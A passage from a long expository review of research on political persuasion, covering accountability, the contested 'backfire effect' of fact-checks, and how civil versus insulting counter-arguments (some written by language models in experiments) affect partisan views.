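In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most kinds of accountability do not improve judgment. It helps only when people expect to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. Otherwise it can backfire. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, note that accountability sometimes makes people more defensive and more willing to keep spending on a failing project. Politicians usually have to justify positions they announced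 long ago to audiences whose views they know well, which are especially poor conditions for even-handed thought.

### Arguing with a chatbot

If people talk themselves into whatever they argue, arguing against their own view should make them more moderate, and arguing for it should make them more extreme. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) expected arguing against one's own view to reduce polarisation more than arguing for it, but the immediate results were the opposite.

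Of 527 Americans who identified as Republicans or Democrats, 469 argued in writing with a chatbot and 58 wrote an essay alone. The researchers randomly assigned people to argue for or against their own view on an issue such as voting by mail. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, played an outspoken acquaintance at a party and always argued against the participant's assigned side. People arguing for their own view therefore read a fluent case against it, while people arguing against their own view read a fluent defence of it. The chatbot tried to win in half the conversations and looked for common ground in the other half. The typical conversation lasted about 16 minutes.

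The researchers measured polarisation by how much better people thought of those who agreed with them on the issue than of those who disagreed, and by where people stood on the issue. On both measures, people who had argued for their own view with the chatbot became less polarised than people who had argued against theirs. The differences were about 0.2 standard deviations (p = 0.008 and p = 0.021).

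People's own arguments may still have affected them. In both groups, the chatbot argued the opposite side from the participant, and its arguments seem to have had the stronger effect. The essay results support this reading. Among people arguing for their own view, those who debated the chatbot moved 0.43 standard deviations further towards the other side than those who wrote an essay alone. Among people arguing against their own view, the chatbot made no detectable difference. However, 17% of those told to argue against their own view didn't do so, which probably made that task look less effective than it was.

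Tournament debaters heard opposing arguments for much longer than people debating the chatbot, but their views did not converge. They were trying to win for their side and impress judges, whereas the chatbot's opponents were defending an opinion to a machine, in private. The chatbot may also have argued better than a student with 15 minutes to prepare. Its tone mattered only for people arguing against their own view, who became less polarised when it looked for common ground than when it tried to win (p = 0.021).

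The researchers invited people back after two weeks to argue about a different issue, and 350 returned. Those who had argued against their own view with the chatbot now scored slightly higher on a questionnaire about how readily they take other people's perspectives (p = 0.029), though their scores had not changed during the first session. Those who had argued for their own view gained a little in the first session and nothing afterwards. Zhu and colleagues suggest a "sleeper effect", in which the chatbot's defence of people's real opinion may have stopped them from taking their own opposing arguments seriously at the time, but they may then have forgotten the chatbot's arguments sooner than their own.

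This would fit Janis and King's finding that people are moved more by arguments they make up than by ones they hear, but the evidence for it is weak. The analysis was unplanned and did not adjust for the number of comparisons, and neither group's empathy scores changed significantly over the whole study. About a third of participants dropped out between sessions, women and Republicans more often than others, and only ten of those who returned were in the essay-writing group used for comparison. It is also unclear whether the immediate benefit of arguing for one's own view lasted. By the start of the second session, those participants favoured people who agreed with them about as much as they had at first, but they were now answering about a new issue, so they may still have favoured their own side less on the first one.

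## Correcting a false claim about Iraq's weapons, and the search for backfire

Newspaper readers usually see much less opposing evidence than debaters or people arguing with a chatbot, who hear a whole case against the side they are defending. They may get only a paragraph noting that a politician's claim is untrue. In 2010 two American political scientists reported that such a paragraph could produce a backfire effect, leaving some readers believing the false claim more than they would have without it. This would be an especially clear case of people hardening their beliefs by thinking, because all the new evidence was against the claim. Other researchers, and eventually the original pair, looked for the effect in much larger samples and mostly failed to find it.

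### One extra paragraph in a news story

In autumn 2005, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler asked 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest to read a mock news story about a campaign speech by President George W. Bush. Bush had justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq partly by saying that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. In the story, Bush defended the war in words from a real speech, saying there had been a risk that Saddam would pass weapons to terrorists. The researchers randomly chose some students to read an extra paragraph reporting the CIA's conclusion that Iraq had no stockpiles of such weapons at the time of the invasion and no programme to produce them.

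The students then rated their agreement with a statement that Iraq had an active weapons programme and large stockpiles just before the invasion, but that Saddam hid or destroyed the weapons before American troops arrived. *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) reports that among the 97 students who were not conservatives, 22% of those not given the correction agreed with the statement, compared with 13% of those given it. Among the 33 conservatives, 32% of those not given the correction agreed, compared with 64% of those given it.

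Nyhan and Reifler suggest that conservatives mentally argued against the correction and so ended up with more reasons for their view than before. Taber and Lodge proposed the same mechanism for attitudes. Nyhan and Reifler doubt that distrust of the press could explain the result, because someone who distrusted the news agency would have ignored the correction rather than come to believe the false claim more strongly.

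The conservative sample had only 33 people, split between two groups, so the jump from 32% to 64% amounts to about four extra people agreeing. The margin of error on that difference is roughly 33 points either way. However, the researchers' main analysis used the full five-point scale and all the students, and its result was statistically significant.

The wording may also have contributed. According to the correction, Saddam had decided in the 1990s to destroy known stockpiles of chemical weapons, and students rated a statement that he had hidden or destroyed his weapons. A student who read quickly could have taken the correction as partial confirmation.

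### What happened when the wording changed

In spring 2006, Nyhan and Reifler ran four more experiments with 197 students. They repeated the Iraq experiment with a shorter correction and a simpler statement that Iraq had had an active programme and large stockpiles. The table shows how the correction affected the group most likely to believe each claim.

| Claim | Group most likely to believe it | Effect of the correction on that group |
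|---|---|---|
| Iraq had weapons but hid or destroyed them (2005) | Conservatives | Agreement rose from 32% to 64% |
| Iraq had weapons (2006) | Conservatives | Agreement fell |
| Bush's tax cuts increased government revenue | Conservatives | Agreement rose from 36% to 67% |
| Bush banned stem cell research | Liberals | No detectable effect |
| The US invaded Afghanistan to build a gas pipeline | Liberals | No detectable effect |

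This time the Iraq correction worked on conservatives. Nyhan and Reifler offered several explanations. The Bush administration had by then stopped relying on the weapons to justify the war, conservatives may have come to care less about Iraq, and the simpler statement may have left less room to argue. The correction seemed to backfire among conservative students who named Iraq as the country's most important problem, but there were only eight of them and the effect wasn't statistically significant.

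The tax result was a backfire effect, and the wording of this correction also left room for doubt. It said that tax revenue had fallen from $2 trillion in 2000 to $1.8 trillion in 2003 and had only partly recovered. A conservative could accept every figure and still think that revenue would have fallen further without the tax cuts. That could explain why the correction failed to persuade conservatives, but not why more of them agreed with the claim after reading it.

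In 2006, the researchers also randomly labelled the stories as coming from the New York Times or Fox News, and found that the label did not change the effect of the corrections. This is some evidence against distrust of a liberal press as the explanation, though students may not have noticed the name at the top of the page.

Nyhan and Reifler classified students by ideology but didn't ask beforehand what they believed about weapons or taxes. So even if the backfire was real, their experiments couldn't show whether it came from a wish to protect their political side or from a prior belief about the facts.

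### Why fact-checkers took it seriously

Nyhan and Reifler reported backfire in two of their five experiments and concluded only that corrections can sometimes increase misperceptions in the group most likely to hold them. Nyhan (2021) writes in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* that others often interpreted this work as showing that all corrections are counterproductive, or that backfire is the main reason false beliefs last. ABC News, for example, reported that people ignore or twist facts that contradict their beliefs.

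The idea that corrections strengthen false beliefs spread partly because it would explain why such beliefs survived years of correction, which had baffled journalists. In 2015, after years of coverage of the failure to find weapons in Iraq, 42% of Americans still believed that US troops had found them. In the same year, 29% of Americans, and 43% of Republicans, said that Barack Obama, a Christian, was a Muslim. Some of these people may not have meant what they said, as in other cases of expressive responding, but Nyhan thinks most such answers are sincere.

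The finding also raised the possibility that fact-checkers were doing harm. Sippitt (2019), in *The backfire effect*, a briefing for the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes how journalists repeatedly cited the 2010 experiments as proof that correcting people makes them more stubborn. The New York Times columnist Nicholas Kristof cited them to explain why fact-checking doesn't work very well. Nyhan and Reifler were also pessimistic in *Misinformation and Fact-checking*, their summary of the research for the think tank New America, where they described the best-known misperceptions as widely held and difficult to correct.

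Later experiments also seemed to show corrections backfiring. Nyhan, Reifler and Peter Ubel tested a correction of Sarah Palin's claim that Obama's health reforms would create "death panels" to decide who received care. In a sample of about 900 Americans, the correction strengthened belief in the claim only among Palin supporters who knew a lot about politics. In two further experiments, correcting myths about vaccines reduced belief in the myths, but people already worried about side effects became less willing to vaccinate.

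### Fifty-two claims and no backfire

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter were graduate students when the 2010 paper appeared. They told Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, that they had expected to find backfire among both liberals and conservatives and had planned to work out which issues triggered it. They chose prominent, divisive issues, such as gun violence and crimes by undocumented immigrants, and ran some of their experiments at the height of the 2016 presidential primaries.

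The final version of *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2016) reports five experiments with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues. Participants read misleading statements by politicians of both parties. Some also read a correction, which might be a plain statistic or might call the claim "plainly false". Everyone then said how far they agreed with the claim, and no correction backfired.

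Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) reports that corrections significantly shifted liberals towards the facts on 85% of issues, moderates on 96% and conservatives on 83%. Testing 52 issues in three groups gave 156 chances to find backfire. If the corrections had done nothing, about four of these tests should have shown a significant backfire by chance.

People were more willing to accept a correction when it contradicted the other side, and their beliefs still depended partly on their party. Uncongenial corrections usually moved people toward the correction, but less than congenial ones did.

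Wood and Porter also retested the Iraq claim. An early draft of their paper, covering 36 issues and 8,100 people, reported backfire with Nyhan and Reifler's long statement from 2005, but not with a simpler one. The final version reports no backfire with either statement. The correction changed answers only among liberals who saw the simpler statement. When Wood and Porter made the statements about six other claims more complicated, corrections had less effect on conservatives. A complicated statement may give people more to object to, or may be harder to follow.

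Most participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks and where conservatives are underrepresented. The last experiment therefore compared 1,000 of these workers with 1,000 people from a nationally representative sample, and the two groups generally responded similarly to corrections. A more important limit is that participants answered soon after reading the correction, so the experiments can't show what they believed weeks later.

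Other experiments got similar results. In two experiments reported in *Processing political misinformation* (Swire, Berinsky and colleagues, 2017), about 2,800 Americans rated statements by Donald Trump and were then told which were false and why. Both Republicans and Democrats moved their beliefs substantially toward the facts, though some of the change faded within a week. In an Australian experiment with 370 people, corrections reduced belief in false claims more when the claims came from the participant's preferred politician, because participants had believed those claims more to begin with.

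### How an unsteady answer can look like backfire

Chance may explain some of the results in studies that reported backfire. Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020), in *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, reviewed these studies and noticed that backfire had appeared almost entirely in subgroups, which differed from study to study. The subgroups included Republicans with a strong interest in politics, people worried about vaccine side effects, and attentive right-wing readers of a story about an invented scandal. A researcher who checks ten unrelated subgroups in which a correction has no effect has about a 22% chance of finding a significant backfire in at least one of them.

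The reviewers also found that backfire appeared in 37% of the measurements that used a single question about belief, compared with 8% of those that combined several questions. Answers to a single question tend to vary more by chance, and this alone can make a correction appear to backfire.

Suppose everyone is undecided about a claim, so that each person's real belief in it is 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. Their answers vary randomly, so each time a researcher asks, half of them mark 5, a quarter mark 3 and a quarter mark 7. If the researcher asks twice and does nothing in between, 31% will answer at least two points higher the second time, by moving from 3 to 5 or 7, or from 5 to 7.

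Now suppose a correction, read between the two answers, lowers everyone's real belief by exactly two points. Their second answer is now 1, 3 or 5. About 6% will still go up, from 3 to 5, only because people don't always mark their real belief. A researcher counting these people would conclude that the correction had backfired on one person in sixteen, even though it had lowered everyone's belief.

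Backfire would seem more common if the researcher studied only people who first marked 3 and so seemed sceptical. They had no special doubts and had simply given a low answer that day, but the correction would seem to backfire for a quarter of them. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be followed by ones closer to the average.

Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, tested whether real survey answers behave like this. In two experiments, 388 and 532 Americans rated a mix of 21 false and 21 true claims from 0 to 10. The false claims ranged from the politically important (employers pay women less than men for the same job, which is false in the sense that most of the pay gap comes from the jobs women hold) to the trivial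 (the British spread Marmite contains meat). After each rating, half the participants learned whether the claim was true and read a short explanation. The others got no feedback. Three weeks later, everyone rated the claims again.

In the smaller experiment, people who had read corrections raised their rating of a false claim by two points or more 13% of the time on average, compared with 24% for people who had read no corrections. The increases after corrections are therefore not evidence of backfire. The larger experiment had similar results. None of the 21 claims had significantly more people raise their ratings with a correction than without one.

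The share of people whose ratings rose after a correction varied by claim, from about 5% to about a third. To see why, the researchers measured each claim's test-retest reliability, the correlation between the two ratings given by people who had read no corrections. Claims with lower reliability seemed to backfire more often (ρ = −0.61 in one experiment and −0.73 in the other). How important people thought the claim was, to themselves or to society, made no detectable difference. This is some evidence against Nyhan and Reifler's explanation, which implies that people should resist corrections most on the subjects they find most important.

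These correlations are rough because they are based on only 21 claims. Low reliability can mean either that the question is poor or that people have no settled view to report. In the second case, the correction had little belief to harden.

Nyhan and Reifler asked each student only once, so changes between two answers can't explain their result. But unsteady answers cause a related problem when groups are small, because a few people who happen to answer high can raise a group's average. Researchers are also more likely to publish and remember a surprising difference than the many cases where they found none. Chance and selective reporting together seem the most likely explanation for the 2005 result, though nobody can rule out that Iraq at that moment was an exception, as Porter thought it might have been.

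### Repeating the myth in order to deny it

Some researchers worried that corrections could also backfire through familiarity, whatever the reader's politics or motives. People are more likely to believe something they have heard before (the illusory truth effect), and a correction usually has to repeat the false claim, as in "apricot seeds do not cure cancer". If readers later remember the link between apricot seeds and cancer but forget the "not", the correction may have spread the myth. This is called the familiarity backfire effect.

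The main evidence came from an experiment by Skurnik and colleagues. People who had seen a flyer setting out myths and facts about the flu vaccine reported less favourable attitudes to vaccination than people who had not. Other researchers often cited the experiment, but it is hard to assess because it was never published, and attempts to repeat it failed. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* describes a failed attempt to replicate a different, published vaccine experiment. The replication used several questions instead of one and tested people again after a week.

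Backfire seemed most likely with claims that people had never heard, because a correction would introduce them to the myth. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences* reports a small backfire after a week in one experiment, and a preregistered second experiment to replicate it. Overall, the researchers found that corrections of unfamiliar claims did not generally leave people believing them more than people who had seen neither claim nor correction.

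Prike and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, ran three experiments with 1,156 people to follow up a different report of the effect. Participants read invented news stories, such as one about a footballer left out of an important match. In one version, the team's chairman said that the player's absence was not due to a failed drug test, although the story had never mentioned one. The researchers then asked open questions about the event and counted how often people mentioned drugs.

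The correction did not backfire straight away or after a week. In the third experiment, Prike and colleagues chose stories in which readers might doubt the denial. When readers were sceptical, the correction backfired in their written answers, but not in their ratings of the explanation on a scale. This deserves a follow-up, because it makes sense that an unprompted denial would raise suspicion. A reader who wonders why the chairman mentioned drugs at all is drawing an inference about the chairman, which requires neither a wish to believe the story nor a failure of memory.

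Repeating a false claim without correcting it can still increase belief in it. In Swire-Thompson and colleagues' experiments, people who only rated the false claims twice believed them slightly more the second time. In another experiment, described in the 2020 review, seeing a false headline once raised belief by about as much as a "disputed" label lowered it. Someone who sees the headline once without the label and once with it may therefore end up believing it about as much as they did at the start.

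Advice to communicators has changed accordingly. Skeptical Science's *The Debunking Handbook 2020* (2020), written with many of the researchers in this field, advises against holding back a correction for fear of backfire. The 2020 review also recommends putting the correction in the headline, since many people read no further.

### How much a correction changes

Corrections usually reduce belief in a false claim without removing it. In 2021 Porter and Wood reported experiments on 22 fact-checks, run at the same time in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. The fact-checks lowered belief in the false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

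Nyhan and Reifler also tested real fact-checks, written by the American organisation PolitiFact during the 2014 election campaign. They sent a representative panel of 1,000 Americans either fact-checks or unrelated press releases in a series of short surveys. By the final survey, the fact-checks had raised the share of correct answers by 17 percentage points among people who knew a lot about politics and 11 points among those who knew little, with little difference between the parties. But anyone who answered a question about a fact-check wrongly had to read the fact-check again, which few newspaper readers would do.

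In 2023 Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín started a dispute about whether corrections work at all on scientific subjects such as vaccines and climate change. They pooled 75 studies and concluded that attempts to debunk science misinformation were unsuccessful on average. They estimated an effect of 0.11 standard deviations (d = 0.11), a unit that allows comparison between experiments that used different scales, with a plausible range from −0.04 to 0.26. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) argued in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that this null result came from combining two quite different measurements.

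A full experiment on corrections has three groups. One never sees the false claim, another sees it, and a third sees it and then reads a correction. Suppose that belief averages 4 out of 10 in the group that saw nothing and 6 in the group that saw only the claim, with a standard deviation of 2. The correction effect is how far the corrected group falls below 6. The persistence effect is how far it remains above 4. Chan and Albarracín reversed the sign of the persistence effect and averaged the two kinds of result together. If both counted equally, different outcomes would give these scores:

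| Average belief after the correction | Correction effect | Persistence effect | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (all the damage undone) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 (half undone) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 5.5 (a quarter undone) | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 6 (nothing undone) | 0.00 | 1.00 | −0.50 |

A combined score of zero therefore means that the correction undid half the damage, not that it did nothing. In their published reply, Chan and Albarracín (2025) agree that zero means as much correction as persistence, and add that a negative score would signal backfire. But the score in the third row is negative even though the correction reduced belief. In this example, a correction that left people believing the claim more than if they had read only the claim would score below −0.50.

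Chan and Albarracín say that they never claimed corrections have no effect. They estimate the effect of correction alone at d = 0.39, with a plausible range from 0.28 to 0.50. At 0.39, the average person who read a correction believed the claim less than about 65% of the people who had not read one. The effect is modest, and much smaller than the 1.14 to 1.33 that they and others had estimated in an earlier analysis not restricted to science. The 0.39 measures how much corrections reduce belief, while the 0.11 roughly indicates whether they remove more of a false claim's influence than they leave behind.

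The reply gives several reasons for combining the measurements. Only 28% of the experiments reported both, so using either one alone would have discarded data. The two sets of results also seemed to have opposite publication biases. Researchers studying corrections may be reluctant to publish ones that failed, while researchers studying persistence may be reluctant to publish cases where little persisted. The combined results looked more balanced, but opposite biases can cancel on a graph while both remain in the data, so the balance doesn't show that 0.11 is accurate. The same evidence suggests that 0.39 is somewhat too high, because some failed corrections are probably missing from it.

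The two teams also disagreed about whether the original paper had misled people. Butler and colleagues judged that about 35% of 52 papers that cited it used it as evidence that corrections of science misinformation have little or no effect. Chan and Albarracín counted only six in the same set. One of the six, a 2025 work that Albarracín co-wrote, stated that the effect of the correction had not reached statistical significance. If someone who helped devise the measure could describe it this way, other readers could easily have misunderstood it.

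### Where corrections stop

Nyhan now thinks false beliefs last for more ordinary reasons than backfire, one of which is that the effects of corrections fade. In April 2011 Obama released his full birth certificate, which contradicted the rumour that he was born abroad about as conclusively as any document could. Belief that he was born in the United States rose immediately, but had returned to its earlier level by 2012. Meanwhile, politicians and commentators whom Republicans trusted kept repeating the rumour. The American Psychological Association's 2025 consensus statement on health misinformation accordingly recommends repeating corrections often.

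Many people never see the correction. In the weeks before the 2016 election, fewer than half of the Americans who visited an untrustworthy website also visited a major fact-checking site. Only 3% of those who read an article that fact-checkers had examined also read the fact-check. Experiments put the correction in front of people, so they can show how it affects those who read it, but they provide little evidence of how many would read it outside the experiment.

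People may accept a correction without drawing any political conclusion from it. In 2016 Nyhan and Reifler joined their critics, Wood and Porter, to test corrections of two claims by Donald Trump. Trump had said in his speech accepting the Republican nomination that violent crime had risen substantially, and in a presidential debate that jobs were leaving for Mexico. Sippitt describes the experiments, which involved about 4,200 people for the speech and 1,500 on the night of the debate. Corrections based on official statistics made both Clinton and Trump supporters more accurate, but did not change how either group felt about Trump.

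Trump supporters who read the corrected story about crime rated the article as less accurate and less fair than those who read it uncorrected. They also had a lower opinion of the crime statistics. Some read a version in which Trump's former campaign manager questioned the figures, and there was some evidence that this weakened the correction. So people can rate evidence poorly when it goes against their views and still shift their beliefs towards it, as they did with the death penalty studies.

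Keeping the same opinion of a candidate after one correction isn't necessarily motivated reasoning. A voter who supported Trump for his views on immigration or judges had little reason to reconsider on learning that crime had fallen. In the Australian experiment, people thought less of a politician after seeing four false statements corrected and only one true statement confirmed. When researchers repeated the experiment in the United States, feelings towards the politicians barely changed. Wood and Porter likewise found that corrections did not change policy preferences. In these experiments, people gave up part of a false belief but kept the political view it had seemed to support.

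## Counter-arguments on the issue a person cares about most

Corrections often concern claims that readers have never thought much about, so readers may accept the corrections because they have little stake in the claims. Taber and Lodge predicted that people with the strongest attitudes would be the most biased, and argued that earlier studies had failed to find polarisation because they had not provoked strong enough feelings. Most later experiments can't test this explanation, because the researchers, not the participants, chose the issues. Guess and Coppock asked about gun laws just after a mass shooting, but a participant might have cared far more about the treatment of veterans.

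Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, had worked with Porter and Wood on misinformation about COVID-19. He was surprised that even sceptical people often shifted their beliefs towards the evidence. In *The Fairest Test*, Velez imagines Lodge and Taber replying, "These aren't beliefs worth defending." He decided that the fairest test of their theory would start by asking each person what they cared about.

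### Arguments written for one reader

In *Confronting Core Issues*, Velez and Liu (2024) ran five online experiments in which participants named a political issue they cared deeply about and wrote a sentence giving their position. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 turned the sentence into a statement that the participant could rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and wrote arguments about it. The last three experiments used the more advanced GPT-3.5. Someone who supported universal healthcare might read that it would lead to long waits for non-urgent treatment. In a separate test, people judged GPT-3's opposing arguments to be about as persuasive as ones written by humans.

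The researchers recruited 2,141 people for the first experiment, in autumn 2022, and 1,782 of them received usable arguments. Each person read four one-sentence arguments for their position, four against it, or two of each, and wrote down their thoughts about them. The researchers told half the participants to focus on whether each argument was true, and the other half not to worry about accuracy but to stay consistent with their existing beliefs.

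People dismissed or rejected about 25% of the arguments when all four opposed their position, compared with 9% when all four supported it. But their agreement with their own position hardly changed, even among those told to stay consistent. People in that group who read arguments on both sides were 0.9 points less certain, on a 0-to-100 scale, than people who read only supporting ones.

Participants had rated their views just before reading the arguments, so they may have repeated their first answers. In the second experiment, 1,591 people gave their views and 1,313 returned a week later to read the arguments. They also chose a minor issue, one they followed but had no strong opinion on. Average certainty was 96 out of 100 on the main issue and 65 on the minor one. On the main issue, 81% gave the same agreement rating a week later, compared with 44% on the minor one, so the method found views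 that people held firmly.

People rated arguments for their own side 2.7 points higher than opposing ones on their main issue, and about 0.5 points higher on the minor one, using a seven-point scale of strength. The larger bias on the main issue did not make them more extreme. Among those told to focus on accuracy, people who read opposing or mixed arguments were about 0.2 points less certain of their main position, on a nine-point scale, than people who read only supporting ones. Opposing arguments lowered certainty more on the minor issue, by about 0.5 points.

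The third experiment, with 2,000 people, replaced the short sentences with a civil but passionate paragraph by someone who strongly disagreed. A comparison group read an unrelated text in the style of a news story. People who read the rebuttal agreed with their own position 0.51 points less than the comparison group did, but their certainty did not change. The drop in agreement was larger among people who knew more about politics, which is the opposite of what the motivated reflection account predicts.

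### No room at the top of the scale

Some hardening might still have gone undetected, because most participants had already given the highest possible answer and could not move up, a problem known as a ceiling effect. In the first experiment, 89% chose 7 out of 7 for agreement and 70% chose 100 out of 100 for certainty.

A ceiling can also make people look more moderate than they are. In the third experiment, 68% of the comparison group chose 7. If a rebuttal pushed half of all readers one step towards moderation and the other half one step towards extremity, the average view would stay the same. Of every 100 readers, 68 would start at 7. Half of these would drop to 6, while the other 34 would harden but could still only answer 7. The remaining 32 could move either way, so their changes would cancel out. The average answer would therefore fall by 0.34. Few real rebuttals would split readers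 so evenly, but this effect could explain part of the measured fall of 0.51.

Velez and Liu therefore tested new questions on 338 people and kept two sets. One asked how willing people were to defend their position in situations such as a live interview or a campus speech. The other, called attitude extremity, asked whether they would do things like end a friendship, risk personal harm or go to jail for it. About 13% of people scored the maximum on the first scale and fewer than 1% on the second, so most people could still score higher on both.

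### Adding insults

The fourth experiment, in October 2023, used the new scales and a harsher message. The researchers told the model to write an emotionally charged paragraph directly attacking what the person had said. Someone who wanted free public universities read that the idea was "absolutely absurd" and that it was time to "stop expecting handouts". Among 2,017 people, those who read such an attack became more willing to defend their position and make sacrifices for it than those who read an unrelated text.

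Because the researchers had changed both the tone and the questions, they ran a fifth experiment with 1,922 people, who read an insulting paragraph, a civil one or an unrelated text. The table shows the effects of opposing arguments on people's main issue in all five experiments. The comparison groups read supporting arguments in the first two and unrelated texts in the others.

| Experiment | Opposing arguments | Agreement (1–3) or extremity (4–5) | Certainty (1–3) or willingness to defend (4–5) |
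|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neutral sentences | No detectable change | Little or no change |
| 2 | Neutral sentences | No detectable change | Slightly lower |
| 3 | Civil paragraph | Lower by 0.51 | No detectable change |
| 5 | Civil paragraph | No detectable change | Lower by 0.22 |
| 4 | Insulting paragraph | Higher by 0.18 | Higher by 0.19 |
| 5 | Insulting paragraph | Higher by 0.20 | No detectable change |

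Civil arguments never hardened people's views, even on the new scales, and sometimes softened them. Velez and Liu call the effect of the insults attitude polarisation. Each participant read a different text, but if people on both sides of an issue reacted to insults this way, the two sides would move apart.

The evidence that insults harden views is good but not overwhelming. Extremity rose in both experiments, but willingness to defend one's position did not rise in both. In the fifth experiment, extremity rose by 0.20 after the insulting paragraph and by 0.09 after the civil one, each with a standard error of 0.07, so the difference could easily be chance. The model also wrote the two paragraphs separately, so they may have differed in their reasons as well as their language.

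It is also unclear what hardened. The new scales measure what people say they would do for a view, not how sure they are that it is right. Someone who has just read that their opinion is absurd may answer back by saying they would go to jail for it. That would be close to expressive responding, although the person would be showing loyalty to a cause and not necessarily to a party.

### Hostility with the same evidence

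Kim (2025), in *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts*, kept the evidence the same but varied how hostile the context was. The paper's two experiments were about the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health law. In the first, 1,514 Americans read either an unrelated article or one presenting strong or weak evidence that the law was speeding up or slowing the growth of health costs. Democrats and Republicans both moved towards the evidence, even when it went against their party's side. Stronger evidence moved people further, and weak evidence did not make them more partisan. The effects had mostly disappeared 80 days later, and they faded no faster when the evidence went against people's side than when it supported it.

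The second experiment had 4,506 participants. Some first wrote about why they were dissatisfied with their own party, and others wrote about why they preferred it and disliked the other party. They then read an unrelated message or one with evidence about the law. Half of the messages about the law were civil, and half added insults, such as calling Republicans in Washington "idiotic".

Among people who had criticised their own party and read a civil message, uncongenial evidence moved attitudes to the law by 6 percentage points and congenial evidence by 4. When the writing task, the message or both were hostile, uncongenial evidence moved attitudes by 3 points and congenial evidence by 7. The evidence left Democrats and Republicans about 5 points further apart on average in these hostile conditions, but brought them slightly closer together in the non-hostile condition.

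This is stronger evidence of a motive than most experiments provide. Kim assigned the hostility at random, so the groups had, on average, the same prior beliefs about the law and the same party loyalties. Ann and Bob's calculation can't explain why the same evidence would persuade one group less than another when both started with the same beliefs.

The non-hostile group had just written complaints about their own party, which may have made them unusually open-minded, although the first experiment found similar openness without this task. Writing about the other party's faults may also have brought to mind reasons to doubt its arguments, as well as a wish to reject them. On average, hostility weakened the effect of uncongenial evidence but did not reverse it, so Kim's results support the claim that hostility makes people harder to persuade more than the claim that arguments backfire.

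### Sarcasm in a social media reply

A larger experiment on issues that mattered to participants found that tone did not affect their views. In *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025) asked party supporters in the United States and the United Kingdom to write a social media post about a political issue they cared about. GPT-4 then wrote a reply from an imaginary user who disagreed. The researchers randomly varied whether the reply was respectful or sarcastic, whether it gave evidence or only expressed emotion, whether it showed willingness to compromise, and whether its author named a party. The main analysis covered 3,303 people.

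People who received a respectful reply were 9 percentage points more likely to write a high-quality answer, meaning one that gave a proper reason or offered compromise without being rude or attacking a party. They also became more open to the idea that others might have valid reasons to disagree. But neither tone nor any other feature of the reply changed how strongly people held their position or how certain they were of it. The researchers had tried to reduce ceiling effects by wording the statements in especially strong terms, such as "in all circumstances".

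This doesn't directly contradict Velez and Liu, who found hardening on questions about costs and public defence, which the Copenhagen team didn't ask. The Copenhagen sarcasm was also milder, a line or two such as "Oh brilliant!", whereas Velez and Liu's participants read a whole paragraph of attack. Because everyone in the Copenhagen experiment read some kind of disagreement, it can show whether tone made a difference, but not whether the replies changed people's opinions at all. Still, it is the larger study comparing the two kinds of tone, and its results suggest that ordinary online rudeness does not harden people's opinions much.

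### Distrust, anger or expecting a fight

One way an insult could change how people respond to an argument is by making them trust the writer less. In the Copenhagen experiment, sarcasm made people think the argument was weaker and its author less well informed, whether or not the reply contained evidence. But as Nyhan and Reifler argued about the Iraq correction, distrust should lead people to ignore a message rather than harden against it.

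Anger better explains why beliefs harden. *Incivility Diminishes Interest in What Politicians Have to Say* describes earlier findings that rude political messages hold people's attention but also provoke outrage at the sender. Velez and Liu suggest that people may meet aggression with aggression and become more entrenched as they do so. The Copenhagen participants did answer disrespect with disrespect. *Partisan Animosity as Blame* interprets the insults in Velez and Liu's study as harsh blame, which would make the reader feel personally accused. Such blame is close to a threat to identity because it attacks both the belief and the person for holding it.

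None of these experiments separated anger from threat. To do so, researchers could insult people about something unrelated before showing them a civil argument on their main issue. Their views should still harden if anger alone is enough, but not if people have to feel that someone is attacking the belief itself. Kim's writing task partly tested this. Republicans who had written about disliking Democrats were unmoved by civil evidence in favour of the health law, while those who had criticised their own party became 6 points more favourable to it. The message contained no insults, so distrust of a rude writer can't explain the difference.

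People may even come to a political discussion already hostile. Groenendyk and Krupnikov (2021), in *What Motivates Reasoning?*, argue that people defend their views when they expect a contest, as in a debate, and listen more openly when they expect to look for agreement, as in a group deliberation. In their first experiment, each person read one of six words (politics, disagreement, debate, deliberation, democracy or sports) and described what came to mind. People associated politics, debate and disagreement with conflict, and deliberation and democracy with consensus.

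In a second experiment, the researchers showed people policy statements and varied only the label introducing them. People argued against statements that conflicted with their views when the label said that the information was "political" or that they might disagree with it. They did not do this when the label called it "additional" information. The researchers take this to mean that political subjects provoke counter-arguing because people expect conflict over them. The label may also have been a reasonable warning, since people have some grounds for suspecting that a statement labelled political is one-sided.

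In a third experiment, Groenendyk and Krupnikov tried to make some participants want to be open-minded by telling them about an invented study that linked open-mindedness with success in life. These people put more effort into fairly considering information that went against their views, but became no better at telling strong arguments from weak ones. They seem to have wanted to be open-minded more than to be right. This is still a directional goal, because they were reasoning towards a flattering conclusion about themselves, but here it made them more receptive to the other side.

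## Answering a conspiracy believer's own reasons

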